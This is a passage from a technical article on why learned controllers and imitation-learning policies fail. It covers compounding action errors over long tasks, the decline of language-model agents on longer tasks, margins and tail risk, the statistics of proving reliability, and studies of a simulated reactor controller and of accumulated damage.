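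The bound still applies when the controller receives a stack of past observations, a common remedy for hidden state. The optimal controller already uses the entire history through its Kalman filter, so extra memory would not improve it. The limitation is how little information the training recordings contain about the plant, and rearranging them into longer inputs adds none. In aliasing, by contrast, the policy lacks information about the current state. The theorem covers only linear controllers that stay fixed after training, and it holds only once N is large enough. It does not cover a policy that keeps learning during operation or, strictly, a neural network that computes a nonlinear function of the stacked observations.

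The bound also assumes useful recordings and a model of the right form. Suppose a plant follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t), and every recording comes from a controller that always applies u = −kx. An engineer can then estimate a − bk from the data, but not a and b separately, however long the recordings are. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in which the recordings come from a nearly optimal controller, and the remedy is to deliberately vary its actions. A wrong model form is harder to repair. If the engineer fixes one entry of B at a value that is wrong by ε, the excess cost levels off at an amount proportional to ε²H, however much data is collected.

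### Balancing a pole from camera images

Earlier experiments had found a similar pattern. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021), Xu, Lee and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated one-metre pole on a moving cart. The controller received only the horizontal position of the highest visible point on the pole, and the team lowered that point by hiding more of the top. The position was exact in one version, while in the others a neural network estimated it from depth images (typical error 0.03% of the range) or colour images (0.25%).

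The theory behind the experiment comes from *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016). When someone balances a stick while looking at a low point on it, that point seems to stand still at a certain speed of swing, although the stick is moving. Control theory calls this rate an unstable zero. As the person looks lower, the zero approaches the unstable pole, which is the rate at which the stick naturally falls, and the fall becomes harder to detect. The two rates set a minimum for how much the loop must amplify sensor noise at the worst frequency, and no controller can get below it while the stick is near upright.

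The table gives this minimum for the simulated cart, calculated with the formula Xu and colleagues use. The other columns give the share of 100 trials in which a reinforcement-learning policy kept the pole up for the full ten seconds.

| Highest visible point | Minimum noise amplification | Exact position | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
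| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The policy tolerated an average error of 0.25% in most trials when the whole pole was visible, but the same error made it fail when the top tenth was hidden. The policy received the last 200 position estimates, or four seconds of history, so a lack of memory is unlikely to explain the failures. Training also took longer when the visible point was lower on the pole.

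Noise amplification alone cannot explain the bottom row, where positions were exact and there was no sensor noise to amplify. The policy still went from always succeeding at 0.8 m to never succeeding at 0.7 m, where it lasted 1.8 seconds on average. Xu and colleagues suspected that on such a plant only nearly optimal policies earn enough reward to learn from. The 2026 theory gives a more general explanation. Hiding the top of the pole moves the zero towards the unstable pole, as shrinking ξ does in the second example of Lee and colleagues, and the harm from small errors in what the learner has inferred about the plant grows faster than the data can correct them. The theory explains the direction of the results but not the percentages, because the cart-pole policy was a neural network that collected its own data.

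The same experiments show that more data does not always help. The team also fitted linear models to recordings and designed robust controllers from them. These controllers stopped improving after a few hundred data points and usually did worse than reinforcement learning. With exact positions and the whole pole in view, they succeeded in 76% of trials. They balanced the pole well from small starting angles but dropped it almost at once from larger ones, which the team attributes to the linear model. With colour images at 0.9 m, however, they succeeded in 31% of trials, compared with 1% for the reinforcement learning policy.

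### Which margins engineers can restore

Doyle's example is a fragile design for a plant that other controllers handle well. One old remedy is to design the filter for fictitious noise. If the engineer keeps the regulator gain of 10 but computes the filter as if a disturbance of intensity one million entered through the actuator alone, the tolerable range of m widens from 0.93–1.01 to about 0.27–3.1. However, the filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise. H-infinity control, the method behind the robust cart-pole controllers, builds this caution into the objective by minimising the worst-case amplification of disturbances instead of the average cost.

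Learned perception involves a similar trade-off. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that an estimator tuned to minimize error under its training conditions tends to do badly when the sensor's noise differs from what it learned. More varied training data makes the estimator more robust but limits its accuracy in normal conditions. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) designs the controller to account for perception error and derives a region around the training data where that error stays bounded. Whether such a design exists depends on how well the actuators can influence the state and how well the sensors reveal it.

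A better sensor helps if it measures something more useful. The cart-pole policy with colour images went from 1% to 58% success when the camera's view included the last ten centimetres of the pole. Reducing noise alone helps less reliably, because the optimal controller then has higher gains. In the first example of Lee and colleagues, learning becomes harder as sensor noise and the penalty on control effort decrease together. They also treat the sensor as a design choice, and in one case find that the best setting depends on the amount of data. With few recordings, it is better to choose a sensor that makes the plant easier to identify, even though another would allow better control once the plant is known.

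Some plants remain fragile under any controller. They include unstable plants whose zeros lie close to their unstable poles or whose feedback is slow. For a person balancing a stick with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, Leong and Doyle's formula gives a minimum noise amplification of about 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 6.7 for a 25-centimetre stick, even if the person looks at the best point on the stick. Lee and colleagues add ill-conditioned plants, such as high-purity distillation columns, which respond strongly to some combinations of actions and weakly to others. If the limit is unacceptable, the engineer has to change the plant, its sensors or its actuators.

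Aircraft designers have run into such a limit with conventional controllers. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable in pitch that a deviation could double in about 0.12 seconds. Military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees, and design teams argued for years over why they could not reach it. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) revisits a short calculation by the control engineer Gunter Stein, who estimated that an idealised design could guarantee a margin of about 34 degrees. Grauer disputes some of the hardware limits Stein assumed, but detailed models of the aircraft at Mach 0.9 also have a phase margin of only about 35 degrees. The two X-29s made 374 test flights under relaxed requirements, and NASA's newer X-59 has needed a similar relaxation.

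## How small action errors grow with the length of a task

A learned policy is slightly wrong in almost every action, and each error changes the state in which it takes the next one. Whether these errors fade or build up depends more on the stability of the feedback loop than on their size. A simple model is

e(t+1) = λ e(t) + ε

Let e(t) be the distance from the expert's path after t steps, starting at zero. Each step multiplies the existing distance by λ and adds a new error ε. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the task takes 100 steps. With λ = 0.95, the distance ends near 0.02 and would stay there in a longer task, because each step then shrinks the existing distance by about as much as the new error adds. With λ = 1, the errors add up to 0.1. With λ = 1.05, the distance reaches about 2.6, although it is only 0.21 after 50 steps.

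Greater accuracy helps much less than greater stability. At λ = 1.05, a policy with errors ten times smaller takes only 47 more steps to reach the same distance of 2.6. At λ = 0.95, the original policy stays within a distance of 0.02.

λ depends on both the machine and the policy. Suppose a machine on its own shrinks a deviation to 0.9 of its size at each step, but the policy's response adds back 0.15 of it. Then λ is 1.05, even though the machine alone would have returned to its path. Recordings of an expert who stays close to the path let an engineer measure ε, but they contain little information about λ because they show few deviations.

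### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much this can harm behaviour cloning. A mistake is any action that differs from the expert's, and ε is now the probability of a mistake in the states the expert visits. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε.

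One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can affect. After a mistake, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it acts wrongly at every remaining step. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 100, although 1,000 separate predictions at that error rate would contain only 0.1 mistakes on average. Once ε reaches 1/H, the bound equals the worst possible cost, so it no longer guarantees anything.

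Small errors do compound this badly in some tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. One wrong output makes all later ones wrong until another mistake cancels it. If the program errs once in 1,000 steps when the previous output is correct, an average of about 4.7 outputs in a sequence of 100 will be wrong.

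The same paper introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), the method that stopped latching in the lever game. Over several rounds of running the policy, labelling and retraining, the data come to include situations caused by the policy's own mistakes.

This changes the bound to uHε plus a constant. The error rate ε is now measured on states that the policy itself visits, and u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action causes if the expert takes over right after it. If an expert driver can bring the car back to the middle of its lane within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to H. But if the wrong action puts the car in a state from which even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic in H again.

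Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. The policy set the steering five times a second from a small image. With plain imitation, extra laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., plain imitators often got stuck against obstacles. Their expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings did not show how to get free of one.

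DAgger requires letting a half-trained policy take control, so the policy may fall, which is harmless in a game but risky on a real machine. It also requires an expert who can judge the right action in whatever situation follows.

### Discrete actions and the logarithmic loss

For years, the theory suggested that DAgger had a clear advantage over behaviour cloning on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this advantage disappears if behaviour cloning minimises the logarithmic loss. This is the sum of log(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. If the expert is deterministic, the policy's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

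8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, n is the number of demonstrations and R is the range of the total reward for the whole task. The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. The policy's run is the same as an expert's run until the policy first departs from the expert's choice, so the shortfall is at most R times the probability that it ever departs. Minimising the logarithmic loss brings the policy's distribution over whole runs closer to the expert's, and the upper bound on the distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n for any H.

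This result requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, since otherwise ln N grows with H. It also requires R to stay fixed, as it does when a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the shortfall grows linearly with H, which is still better than quadratic growth. An expert who acts partly at random is harder to imitate, and with a reward at every step the number of demonstrations needed can grow as H².

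The expert's policy must also be among the candidates. This condition can fail when the expert knows something hidden from the learner, as it did with the expert who knew whether a child was behind the van.

Foster and colleagues prove that, where the conditions hold, no method, including DAgger, can do better in general without further assumptions about the candidate policies. They also trained imitators on the Atari game BeamRider and the simulated robot Walker2d. With the total reward normalised, the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the horizon on either task.

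### Why continuous actions are harder

The guarantee for discrete actions relies on matching the expert's choice exactly. A policy can do that with chess moves or words, but a steering angle is a real number, and a policy that is wrong by a hundredth of a degree at every step never matches the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example where n samples are enough to learn such a number to within about 1/n, but the learner still almost never matches it exactly. The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues then give no useful guarantee.

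Their main theorem concerns machines that seem easy to control, because deviations from their path die away exponentially both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The expert is deterministic, and its actions vary smoothly with the state. The imitator must also be smooth and act on the current state alone. It may add random noise if the noise has the same distribution in every state. A standard network that outputs a single action roughly fits this description.

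Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which an imitator's error on the expert's data can be as small as εₙ, which shrinks as the number n of demonstrations grows. But in operation, any such imitator has an expected excess cost of at least a constant times 1.05^H × εₙ on some member of the family, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. Over 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000. The result holds for any training method, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the learner has no further contact with the machine or the expert.

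The proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. With the parameter of the construction set to 0.2, the state has two components, p and q. Without control, machine A follows

p(t+1) = 1.2 p(t) + 0.3 q(t)
q(t+1) = −0.3 p(t) + 0.6 q(t)

and machine B follows

p(t+1) = −0.95 p(t) + 0.3 q(t)
q(t+1) = 0.6 q(t)

Both machines return to zero by themselves. On machine A, p would grow by 20% a step on its own, but its interaction with q counteracts this growth. Each machine has its own expert, and an action adds a number to each component. Both experts add −0.3q to p to remove the influence of q, and cancel the effect of p on its own next value by adding −1.2p on machine A and 0.95p on machine B. A's expert also adds 0.3p to q. With their own experts, the two machines behave identically. In one step, p goes to zero and q shrinks by 40%.

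In the demonstrations of this behaviour, p is always zero, so they show the −0.3q but not how to respond to p. An imitator that copies the −0.3q must choose its own response, a × p. On machine A, each step then multiplies p by 1.2 + a, so the loop is stable only if a lies between −2.2 and −0.2. On machine B the factor is a − 0.95, so a must lie between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a stabilises both machines. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the size of p grow by 7.5% a step on either machine. Taking no action at all would be safe on both, but it would not imitate the expert.

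The error can grow only after p moves away from zero. In the full construction, half the runs start in another part of the state space, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the imitator can learn only approximately. There, the expert brings p exactly to zero, but the imitator misses by about εₙ, and the following steps multiply this error. An engineer who knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by accepting only policies that are stable on the real machine.

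The result is worse if the machine is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings can then suffer an error of at least a constant times 2^H × εₙ, up to a ceiling. This holds even for algorithms that produce policies with memory, randomness or abrupt changes of action. After 30 steps at this rate, an error of one billionth grows to about 1. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, about 43 for a task of 100 steps, so it does not cover the simplest unstable machines.

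The team also simulated the difficult stable machine. While a network was being trained with squared error, its error on held-out expert data fell but its error in operation rose. A developer who relied on the held-out error would have continued training and made the policy worse. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies. The theorems show that such machines exist, but they do not show that they are common. Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet the imitators that Foster and colleagues trained on it did not get worse with a longer horizon.

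### How to keep the errors from growing

Action chunking can keep small errors from growing with the length of the task if the machine is stable without feedback. The policy takes one observation, outputs a sequence of actions and executes them all before observing again. During the sequence, the machine's own stability shrinks any deviation, and the policy cannot make it worse by reacting badly. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that the error in operation is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. Their result requires the sequence to exceed a minimum length, which they expect to be short in practice. The actions must also be those a stable policy would take on some stable model of the machine, although the model need not be accurate.

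Predicting a long sequence of actions is not enough if the policy executes only the first one before taking a new observation. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer sequences raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the predicted sequence mattered much less. Executing actions in sequences, called chunking, suits robot arms because a fast low-level controller usually tracks the commanded hand position, which makes the combined system stable. Chunking performed very badly on the Half-Cheetah, which is unstable without feedback. Even on a stable system, the policy cannot respond to anything new until the sequence ends.

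Diffusion policies may help in a different way. They repeatedly refine a random value to produce an action, so the randomness of the action can vary with the state. Engineers usually choose them because they can represent several ways of doing a task, but the randomness may be useful even when the expert does the task only one way. Suppose a machine multiplies a deviation x by either 1.05 or −1.05 at each step, and the policy has no information about which. Any smooth response makes the deviation grow in at least one of the two cases. A policy that adds either 1.05x or −1.05x at random, with equal probability, cancels the deviation half the time and otherwise makes it 2.1 times as large. After ten steps, a deviation remains in about one run in a thousand, but in that run it is nearly 1,700 times its original size.

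In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies did better than plain behaviour cloning, and chunking improved them further. No general guarantee supports this remedy. The same team proves that, for a broad class of random policies whose average action is smooth, an error measure that gives more weight to rare, large failures either still grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with extra data than the training error.

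Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain behaviour cloning in operation grows at most in proportion to H if the demonstrations cover the states around the expert's path widely enough in every direction. The machine may be unstable without control, but the expert must stabilise it, the policies must be smooth and the training error must already be small. In the two-machine example, a few demonstrations that start with p away from zero would show the right response. Skilled experts seldom provide such data because they rarely leave the path.

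Noise injection creates these deviations on purpose. While the expert controls the machine, a program adds a small random disturbance to each action but records the action the expert intended. The disturbances push the machine in the same directions as a policy's action errors would, and the recordings show how the expert recovers. Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum of squared deviations in operation is at most proportional to H times the training error, divided by the square of the noise level. This bound holds if the dynamics and policies are smooth, the expert stabilises the machine, and the noise is below a certain limit.

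The share of demonstrations with noise and the choice of which actions to record also matter. In the proof, half the demonstrations contain no noise. If all of them contained noise, some error could remain even with a great deal of data, because the disturbed paths differ slightly from the path the policy should follow. On the Half-Cheetah, policies that learned from the disturbed actions failed badly, while those that learned from the intended actions improved. One round of noisy demonstrations did about as well there as DAgger and did not require running a half-trained policy. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may not suit highly dexterous tasks. Such disturbances would also be hard to justify for a car in traffic.

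Developers can also divide the range of each continuous action into discrete values, as many vision-language-action models do. The policy can then match the recorded value exactly, but rounding introduces its own error, which Simchowitz and colleagues warn can compound exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the effect of the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy satisfies a probabilistic smoothness condition.

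### Long tasks in language-model agents

A language model chooses each word or word fragment from a finite list, so the milder theory for discrete actions is the relevant one. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how the success of language-model agents declines as tasks get longer. It analysed 10,664 runs of nine models, including six open models with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. Three of the four kinds of task had up to 32 steps: keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and applying a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. This task stopped at 16 steps because the budget ran out.

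The hidden chain produced the steepest decline. Its results for five of the models were:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models succeeded in every run with two steps, but none succeeded in more than 33% of runs with 16. All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, so small differences mean little. These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results show how performance can decline as tasks get longer rather than what current agents can do.

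In longer runs, the first error tended to occur about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. Mittal writes that errors "propagate silently", because no intermediate step looks unusual by itself and a monitor that checks only the final result detects the failure too late. Checking individual steps, where that is possible, would catch the failure earlier.

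Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the amount of text caused the decline. When the agent was given a shortened history, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 each time the number of steps doubled, compared with 0.44 with the full history. Memory therefore helped these agents but did not stop the decline.

These results are consistent with the theory of Foster and colleagues, which concerns a model trained on full-length demonstrations of the task. For such a model, more demonstrations reduce the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. Mittal's agents had no such training for these tasks, and their chance of at least one mistake rose with the number of steps. Even at a constant error rate per step, the chance of success falls geometrically as the task gets longer, but the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to H. The exponential result for continuous actions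 concerns the size of a deviation, which can grow at every step even if the policy makes no new error.

On the hidden chain, some models' success rates fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of the eight-step runs. At the same error rate, it should have succeeded in about 76% of the 16-step runs, but it succeeded in 13%. The quadratic bound of Ross and Bagnell allows for such a decline, because an early mistake can put the agent in situations where further mistakes are more likely. The fall in accuracy per step is weaker evidence of this effect, since the tasks may cause part of the fall. For example, a wrong account balance makes later balances wrong even if the model does every later calculation correctly.

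## How narrow safe regions and costly errors lower the tolerable failure rate

How much error a machine can tolerate depends on the distance between its normal path and the edge of the safe region. Even when a stable feedback loop keeps errors from building up, a random deviation will occasionally exceed that distance, and a long task gives this many chances to happen. The tolerable failure rate then depends on how serious a failure would be. For many machines, that rate is too low for any practical test to confirm.

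### Margin and horizon

Suppose a car has 50 cm of clearance on each side of its path, and its sideways deviation at each step follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its margin is then five standard deviations. The probability p that the deviation exceeds this margin at any one step is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. If the deviations at different steps are independent, the chance of leaving the safe region at least once in H steps is

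1 − (1 − p)^H

which is close to H × p as long as that product is small. Over 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at ten steps a second, the chance is about 0.6%. If the clearance shrinks to 40 cm, the margin falls to four standard deviations and the chance rises to 47%. Losing a fifth of the clearance makes a departure about 80 times as likely.

| Margin (standard deviations) | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
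|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 6% | 47% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.02% |

In this model, the car needs only about 4 cm more clearance to keep the chance at 0.6% over ten times as many steps. The increase is small because Gaussian tails fall off quickly, but real errors often include more large values than a Gaussian distribution has.

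Real deviations are also correlated, since a car that is 30 cm too far left will still be about that far left a tenth of a second later. Correlation concentrates the steps spent outside the region in fewer runs, but their average number stays at 0.63 per run for a margin of four standard deviations. If the deviation took a new value only every 100 steps, the chance of leaving the region during a run would be 0.6% instead of 47%. If it stayed constant for a whole run, only one run in 16,000 would be outside the region, but it would be outside at every step. The chance of leaving never exceeds H × p, whatever the correlation.

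This comparison assumes that the standard deviation stays the same, but in a feedback loop the persistence that correlates the deviations also makes them larger. The earlier model of compounding errors multiplies the deviation by λ at each step. If each step also adds a random error with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the total deviation settles at s / √(1 − λ²), which is 3.2s when λ is 0.95. A clearance of 5s is then only 1.6 standard deviations, and the car is outside the region about 12% of the time. An engineer who measures only the error added at each step would mistake this for a margin of 5 standard deviations.

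### When stopping is the cheaper choice

Suppose an unnecessary stop causes a loss of 1 unit and a failure causes a loss of 10,000. If the chance of failure is p, carrying on has an expected loss of 10,000p. Stopping has a loss of 1, assuming it always prevents the failure, so stopping is the better choice once p exceeds 1 in 10,000.

An imperfect stop raises this threshold. If stopping prevents only half of the failures, the threshold rises to 1 in 5,000. If the stop instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an equally bad failure, as it might in the fast lane of a motorway, the threshold rises to 11 in 10,000.

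The probability p must include every failure that a stop would prevent, not just failure at the next step. Suppose each of 10,000 steps has a risk just below the threshold of 1 in 10,000. A controller that compared each step's risk separately with the threshold would never stop, yet its chance of failing during the run would be about 63%. To keep the whole run below the threshold, the average risk per step must be below 1 in 100 million, which requires a margin of about 5.7 standard deviations. The car with a margin of five has a risk nearly 60 times the threshold, so by that standard it should slow down, take a wider route or not set off.

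A few hundred trial runs cannot show whether a policy meets this threshold. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 97% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and a policy that fails ten times as often still has a 74% chance.

### How much a clean record proves

The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

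(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons with more than 30 patients who have not yet had a particular complication. The "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

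After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%, or 100 times the threshold in the example. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one fails. Adding several such bounds exaggerates the risk because their conservative margins accumulate, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If 300 robot runs produce no collision, dropped load or overheating, three separate bounds add up to 3%, but the same runs bound the chance of any of these failures at 1%.

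For a target of one failure per million hours, the rule requires three million hours without a failure. Running day and night, one machine would need 342 years, and a hundred machines would need nearly three and a half. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, call this rate only "moderate reliability" in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They were concerned with systems such as flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

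Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging, and assumed the trend would continue. On that assumption, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the flight-control target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a neural network makes evidence from earlier tests even harder to reuse, because it can change the policy's behaviour everywhere.

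Redundancy lowers the failure rate much less when the redundant programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If three programs each err once in a million inputs and fail independently, a system that runs once a second and follows the majority should fail only about once in 100 million hours. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Confirming that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system. Policies trained on the same recordings are even less likely to fail independently.

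Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour. If deaths occurred at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the car does no worse than human drivers on injuries.

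Other estimates are also in the billions of miles, including 30 billion from the driver-assistance company Mobileye for a 99.9% improvement over human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for using Gaussian statistics, which are inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, because it comes from the exact formula for a clean record.

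A more basic objection is that careful design gives developers some confidence before testing begins. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that test miles should add to that confidence. It also concedes that the usual assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. Miles driven with last year's software in a dry city, for example, are weaker evidence about this year's software in snow.

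According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but includes a warning that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. This difficulty is one reason engineers turn to formal proof. Simulation can supply many more hours of testing than real machines, but it can reveal only failures whose causes are modeled in the simulator.

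### A reactor controller at three tolerances

An experiment on a simulated nuclear reactor shows how much a reliability figure depends on the width of the acceptable region. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 360 million parameters to change the reactor's power. The model receives the present and desired power as text and outputs six numbers, which set the final position, starting time and speed for each of two banks of control rods. A physics simulator then executes the command and calculates the resulting power.

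The team trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples and tested each version 2,000 times. The table gives the share of runs that ended within a given distance of the desired power.

| Training examples | Within ±1% | Within ±5% | Within ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

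More data helped greatly at every tolerance. But the best model's failure rate is 8%, 2.6% or zero, depending on how large a deviation counts as a failure. By the rule of three, zero failures in 2,000 runs puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on the true rate. At that upper bound, a thousand independent power changes would have a 78% chance of including at least one error above 10%. Such an error would trigger a real reactor's protection system, so it would not necessarily cause an accident.

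The errors were far from Gaussian. The best model's median error was 0.31%, and a Gaussian distribution with that median would exceed 1.2% in only 1 of 100 runs. The actual error exceeded 7.2% in 1 of 100 runs. Nearly all the misses at ±5% came from 75 runs in which the model moved both banks at once. Only 23 of those runs succeeded. An engineer who estimated the tails from typical runs would have missed this problem, but a simple check for commands that move both banks could have caught it.

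Errors above 10% reappeared when the team trained another version on the original set of starting positions for the rods plus a new set, with 50,000 examples of each. These errors occurred in about 0.1% of runs from the original positions and about 1.8% from the new ones, and the largest was 21.2%. This version ended within ±1% in 67.3% of runs from the original positions and 58.4% from the new ones.

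These results concern a single command in simulation. The model receives no measurements while the rods move, so the study does not test whether errors would build up over a sequence of decisions. The study also includes no sensor faults, and the model does not output a confidence level that would help an operator decide when to reject a command. Lee, Roy and colleagues therefore present the model as one possible component of a larger system with independent protection, not as a safe controller on its own.

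### Damage that adds up

Machines can also fail from accumulated wear, as in metal fatigue, even when every step stays within its limit. Under Miner's rule, each load cycle uses up 1/N of a part's life, where N is the number of cycles the part can withstand at that load. *Survival probability of structures under fatigue* (2024) adds up this damage daily from strain sensor readings. It uses the European design code for steel, in which the reference load for each type of joint corresponds to two million cycles. A crane joint that bears this load 1,000 times a day uses up its design life in about five and a half years.

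Such damage can be hard for a reinforcement learning policy to avoid because harmful actions often bring the highest immediate reward. *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) studies this in a simulated bricklayer's career of 49 yearly decisions. Each year, the policy divides the bricklayer's time among seven kinds of work and chooses how hard to work. The best-paid work also does the most damage to the knees. The policy observes this damage only through a pain-like signal that becomes informative once damage exceeds 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

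Careers under the policies trained with PPO ended at an average age of 27.8, when damage was only 0.16. The warning signal was therefore useless in the range where the policies operated, and removing it made no detectable difference. The direct cause was a separate rule that the main kind of work must take up at least 15% of the last five years on average, and the policy had no record of those past shares.

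Maass and Janzen then fixed the division of work so that the policy had to learn only how much effort to set. Under all ten policies, the simulated career lasted until the retirement age of 65, but eight set full effort from the start and reduced it as the knees deteriorated. These policies finished with a joint-preservation score of 0.52, compared with 0.79 for a plan calculated backwards from the end of the career. Below a score of 0.6, the simulated joint deteriorates faster, so reducing effort later could not repair the early damage.

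Within the first 1% of training, the eight policies had settled on full effort for the first year. There is no damage yet in that year, so extra effort brings an immediate reward and the harm comes much later. Training on careers of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years led to the same final score. Starting the policies at low effort increased the number that avoided the pattern from two out of ten to four.

A simulated basketball career produced a similar but weaker pattern in four of ten policies. Both careers run on the same simulation software, and in both the gap depends on accelerating damage. The study therefore shows how this failure can arise, but not how often it would occur in industrial machines.

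If sensors can measure the damage, an engineer can turn a limit on total damage into a limit at every step. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) adds a safety budget to the state. The budget starts at the total damage allowed and falls by the damage done at each step, and the policy must never let it drop below zero. An action that was acceptable early can therefore become unacceptable. If the damage is hidden, the controller has to estimate the remaining budget, and small errors at every step can add up to a large error by the end.

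Evaluators can also check whether small errors add up. In one navigation task, *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if a simulated disc pushes more than about half a pixel into a wall in one step, accumulates more than about one pixel of penetration over the run, or stays in the wall for three steps in a row. Three separate pushes of 0.4 pixels would each stay within the first limit but together exceed the second.

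### The four properties together

An engineer can often manage one of the four properties by relying on the others being absent. The table shows the effect of each property alone and how the others make it harder to manage.

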